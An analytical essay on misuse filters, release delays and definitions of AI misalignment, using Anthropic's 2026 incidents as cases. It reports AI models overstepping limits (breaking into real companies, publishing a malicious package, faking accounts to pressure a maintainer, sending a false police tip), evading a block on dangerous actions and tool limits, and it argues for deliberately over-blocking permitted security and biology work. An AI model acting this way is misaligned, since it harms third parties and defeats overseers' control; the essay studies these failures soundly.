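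Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic divides requests about it into four categories for Fable 5. The first is prohibited work, such as ransomware. The second is high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic intends to block this work until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users. The third is lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5 deliberately blocks a large fraction of these requests as a "safety margin" around the more dangerous ones. The fourth is debugging and other ordinary work, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

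While Fable 5 was offline, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that nobody could block the method Amazon had reported without taking away much of the model's ability to code, since a model that can fix a security flaw must be able to find it. This was too pessimistic about that method, but thezvi was right that coding would suffer, because the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging.

Anthropic made a similar choice about biology. It knew that its filter for Fable 5 would block many legitimate questions, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so a biologist who asks a harmless question may get a weaker answer instead of none. That may not help much if their work needs the stronger model.

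### Holding back a model until its filters improve

If a developer can't make a filter strict enough without blocking too many harmless requests, it can also delay the release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying releases. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is postponing the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. This is separate from its decision to start training its next model later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delays as costly.

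Anthropic's published results for its existing filters are fairly good, but the company considers those filters inadequate for new models. One likely reason is that new models are more capable, so a successful attack can do more harm, and a filter that was good enough for the previous model no longer is.

Anthropic isn't waiting for a perfect filter before releasing its models. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. That fits a low limit on p(x) much better than a limit of zero, which would keep the models off the market indefinitely.

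Holding back a model affects the public as if the model refused every harmless request. People can still use older models, so they lose only the new model's improvements. That loss is small if the filters improve within a few weeks, but it could be large if they take a year. By then, a competitor may also have released an equally capable model with weaker filters.

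## Whether a rare failure shows that a model is misaligned

A developer may refuse to release a model because they think the system is too unreliable for the job or because they think the model is misaligned, meaning roughly that it isn't trying to do what people want. People use the reliability argument to support both conclusions. But its premises are about how often failures happen, who can cause them and whether anyone can undo the harm. These premises are directly relevant to whether to release the system, but none of them is about what the model is trying to do.

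Suppose an agent orders chlorine for water treatment plants. It always tries to follow its instructions, but it misreads one instruction in 10,000 and orders ten times too much. It has no bad aims, but nobody should let it work unsupervised. Now suppose another model would wreck any building it controlled. That model is misaligned, but it is safe to use if its only task is to choose between three background colors for a website.

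To get from harm to misalignment, the argument needs a fourth premise that says what alignment is.

### Behavior or motive

On a behavioral definition, alignment simply is acceptable behavior. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have given it. "Reliably" leaves open how often the model may fail. The strict version removes that freedom:

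4a. A model is aligned only if p(x) stays below a very low limit on every reachable input.

Under 4a, one input with a high p(x) is enough to show that a model is misaligned. This conclusion doesn't depend on the premises about heavy use, attackers and irreversible harm. At most, they explain why someone would want to define misalignment this way.

The definition also has the odd result that disconnecting a model from the web could change it from misaligned to aligned without any change to its weights, because hostile web pages would no longer be reachable. And since the institute's red team has broken every system it tested, probably no current chatbot is aligned in this sense. If so, the label can't help a developer choose between two of them.

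On a motivational definition, alignment depends on what the model is trying to do. Christiano, for example, has called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Anthropic's research on agents in summer 2026 made a related distinction between harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues a motive of its own. Most jailbreaks produce harmful compliance. Since a jailbroken chatbot does something its user wants but its developer has forbidden, whether the jailbreak shows misalignment depends partly on whose wishes count.

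Nobody can observe a model's motive directly, but one test is to change what the model has been told and see whether its behavior changes. If a model attacks a company's server because it has mistaken the server for a practice target, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. If the attack continues, the mistake wasn't the reason for it.

### Mistakes and competent pursuit of a wrong aim

Christiano's distinction between benign failures (mistakes) and malign ones (competent pursuit of a wrong aim) fits the motivational definition well. It suggests a narrower fourth premise:

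4b. A model is aligned only if no reachable input leads to a malign failure.

Like the worst-case standard, this approach covers every input, but it doesn't treat every error as evidence that the model is misaligned. It is also close to what Christiano hoped to achieve.

A malign failure on one input is usually evidence about a wider range of other inputs than a mistake is. A developer who sees a model add two numbers wrongly has reason to distrust it on similar sums. But if the model carries out a skilled plan to steal money, the developer should expect trouble wherever stealing would be useful and possible, even on inputs that look nothing like the first one.

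Christiano's reason for this is that training makes a part of a model skillful only if that part does something on the training data. A skilled plan toward a wrong goal therefore has to come from parts that were already running on ordinary inputs, where they happened to produce acceptable behavior.

Bayes' rule shows how much one such failure could matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a wrong aim. In testing, the model carries out a harmful 50-step plan without a mistake. If the chance of seeing this is 1 in 10 for a model with a wrong aim and 1 in 10,000 for a model that only makes mistakes, the developer should raise its estimate to about 91%. A clumsy error that both kinds of model make equally often would leave the estimate at 1%.

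The one-in-10,000 figure is the argument's weak point. Competence alone doesn't prove that a failure is malign, because a single false belief can easily produce a coherent plan, even though fifty independent mistakes almost never would. A model that has practiced hacking on artificial targets already has the skills it needs to attack a real company, and confusion about which servers are part of the exercise is enough to make it do so.

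A failure can also involve both a mistake and the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. In Christiano's example, a system guesses slightly wrong about what people want, then searches hard for the best way to provide what it guessed.

### Three examples

A murderer might pose as a toxicologist with a dying patient and ask a model what dose of a poison is fatal. If the model answers, it may well still be aligned under the motivational definition, because it was trying to save a life. The behavioral definition gives the same result if "acceptable" depends on what the model could have known, which is how Christiano judged catastrophic decisions in a 2016 post. Real toxicologists could send the same message, so if answering them is acceptable, answering the murderer is too. The model is misaligned only under a definition based on outcomes, and a model could satisfy that definition only by refusing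 the real toxicologists as well.

The excuse that a model was deceived is weaker when the false story is less plausible. A model that believes a user who claims to be the president and to urgently need a nerve agent is at best careless.

A model says it would never help with a weapon, but it helps whenever a certain string of 20 meaningless tokens follows the request. It fails the strict behavioral standard, because an attacker can send the string. Whether it is misaligned under the motivational definition is unclear. The string gives the model no reason to help, so it is more like a drug slipped into someone's coffee than a lie, and people don't usually judge a person's values by what they do while drugged. But the string may be shifting the balance between tendencies the model already had, as an attacker's sentences do in Wolf and colleagues' theory. The question of what such a model is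 "really" trying to do may have two answers rather than one.

Suppose a model behaves well until it meets some unusual circumstance, and then competently does something its developer never wanted. If the circumstance is reachable, the model is misaligned under both the strict behavioral definition and a motivational one. If it is unreachable, the model counts as aligned under the behavioral definition, since no reachable input makes it fail. The motivational definition can be stricter in this case, because the model may still count as misaligned, just as a person who would betray a friend for $10 million is disloyal even if nobody has the money to offer.

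If an unusual circumstance merely confuses the model, as when an old program misreads a new date format, the failure is not a sign of misalignment, however rare or harmful it is.

### What Anthropic blamed for its 2026 incidents

The break-ins by Anthropic's models during safety tests include versions of several of these cases, and the company's explanation changed as it studied them. Its first account mainly blamed false information. Besides the untrue statement about internet access, the test instructions set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* quotes the July account as saying that Mythos 5 had correctly guessed that it was on the open internet but then argued itself back into believing it was in a simulation. In September, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*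 (Stan, 2026) still gave a similar explanation, that the environment had accidentally misled the model and the model had believed it.

By then Anthropic no longer thought this explanation was enough. In its September assessment, it said the July report had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but it added two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they were willing to keep working on the task even when that could hurt someone.

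Much of the evidence came from the kind of test described above, in which researchers went back to a point in the record, changed what the model had seen, and reran it from there. The three models they studied closely responded very differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When questioned during the attack, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that its own actions were permitted. Adding a record showing that the company was an established business hardly changed how often the model targeted the company's site (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the user stopped it completely. The attack seems to have depended on a false belief about permission, which makes it look more like a benign failure.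 The model was still careless, because it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of the replays.

An unreleased research model stopped by itself when it recognized the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, although its original decision to stop had looked like good judgment in July. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 94% chance of stopping within 500. If the chances weren't independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. When the instructions offered a way to give up without a penalty, the same model quit every time shortly after its original target went offline, which suggests that the pressure of an impossible task contributed a lot to its behavior.

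Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, is the hardest to excuse. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of replays. It abandoned the original plan only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

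So false information explains why the model started the attack but not why it continued. If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. But the model mostly gave up once the truth was unmistakable, so it wasn't set on harming real people. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. Still, nobody intended the model to aim at finishing the task without looking too closely at who gets hurt, and I would count pursuing that aim competently as a mild case of malign behavior in Christiano's sense.

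The failure was also informative about other inputs, as a malign failure should be. In 150 simulated exercises with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time. In coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking, it tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of runs. The original failure was rare because such situations were rare, but p(x) was high once Mythos 5 was in one. The exact rates are less informative, because the software running the exercises was trying to provoke bad behavior and the model correctly believed that the exercises were simulated.

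Anthropic also partly blames its own training choices. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way, but it released a version trained without them because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake.

### The UK incident and the October report

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the AI Security Institute that can't be excused by a configuration error, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

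Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. In one of the experiments, described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers edited a summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate didn't fall.

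This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement ended the original plan. The warning's position may explain some of the difference. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that everything is simulated. This is sensible because a model that can excuse any bad behavior this way would otherwise never fail a test. But a model with good reasons to think it is playing a game may behave quite differently outside the game, so testers also have to look at how it reached that conclusion.

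On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases, which it considered much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to persistence. Mythos Preview, for example, hit an error in a university's analysis tool and used a flaw in the server to finish its calculations.

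Other cases look like plain mistakes. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. In another case, where its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, the same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thinks it was making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

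The police showed little interest in that distinction. The department said its filters had marked the tip as spam, but it objected to an AI system presenting invented information as a witness's memory. It called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident "unacceptable", as The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* also reported. A false tip can waste detectives' time whatever the sender intended, so the complaint is about reliability and would still apply if Haiku 4.5 were perfectly aligned.

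Critics also accused Anthropic of giving Congress the more favorable explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Nathan Calvin's charge that the company wrote to Congress blaming the break-ins on the misconfiguration and denying that they were evidence of "misaligned goals", and later walked this back. The letter is defensible if misalignment is defined narrowly by a model's motives, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. But a member of Congress would probably have taken it to mean that the models had behaved properly, which was false.

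### People can be deceived too

One argument for the motivational definition is that people would fail the strict behavioral one. An honest pharmacist can hand over a fatal dose because of a forged prescription, and an honest bank clerk can open the safe at gunpoint. Nobody concludes that the pharmacist wants to kill or that the clerk wants to steal. If people are misaligned whenever even one situation they could face would lead them to do something terrible, then everyone is misaligned, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard.

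The usual reply is that people, unlike models, are not copied and attacked millions of times. If a forged letter fools one clerk in 100, a fraudster has to visit about 100 banks to succeed once, and will probably get caught first. A letter that reliably fools one copy of a model fools every copy. The fraudster can also start a new conversation after each failure, and the model won't remember the previous attempt as a clerk would.

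Because a widely used model runs as many copies, many people can exploit the same weakness. This is an excellent reason to hold the model to a higher standard of reliability than any clerk, but it isn't a reason to call the model misaligned, because copying doesn't change what the weakness is. A million copies of an honest but gullible clerk would be a serious security problem, but they would all still be honest. Copying does make each failure more informative, because one copy's failure is evidence about every other copy, while one clerk's gullibility reveals little about other clerks.

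The comparison also supports less leniency than people usually infer from it. English law accepts duress as a defense to theft but not to murder, so even a person threatened with death must refuse to commit murder. People also distinguish someone who was deceived from someone who avoided finding out the truth. An accountant who signs false books after ignoring a dozen warnings gets little sympathy for believing they were accurate. Mythos 5's conduct is closer to the accountant's than to the pharmacist's.

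### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a safe model more generally. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is safe depends mostly on the context in which it's used, which the model often lacks. Their main example is a phishing email, whose text may be no different from ordinary marketing, with the danger in a link or attachment that the sender adds later. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can misuse, and conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for instance in email filters.

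The argument is hard to answer for misuse of this kind. If a marketer and a criminal send identical text, p(x) is the same for both, so training can't make the model help one and refuse the other. The harm h(x) depends on facts that aren't in x. A rule requiring safe results on every input would therefore stop the model from writing persuasive emails.

The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that how a model responds to the information it has is a property of the model, which can be measured by keeping the situation fixed and changing the model. In the same simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. The automated tester adapted to each model, so the comparison isn't exact, but context alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Mythos 5 also didn't lack information, since separate copies of it readily recognized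 the same evidence as real.

An agent can also change its own context. Narayanan and Kapoor's email filter works because the model that wrote the email isn't trying to get past it. When Anthropic tested how an automatic block on dangerous actions would have affected the Mythos 5 run, the model often tried to get around the block with similar actions, though only in fairly simple ways. As such a model becomes more capable, a developer has less reason to assume that outside defenses will work regardless of what the model is trying to do.

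But defenses outside the model are still the more dependable way to prevent harm. A properly sealed network would have stopped all of Anthropic's break-ins without any change to Mythos 5. UK AISI likewise concluded from its own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
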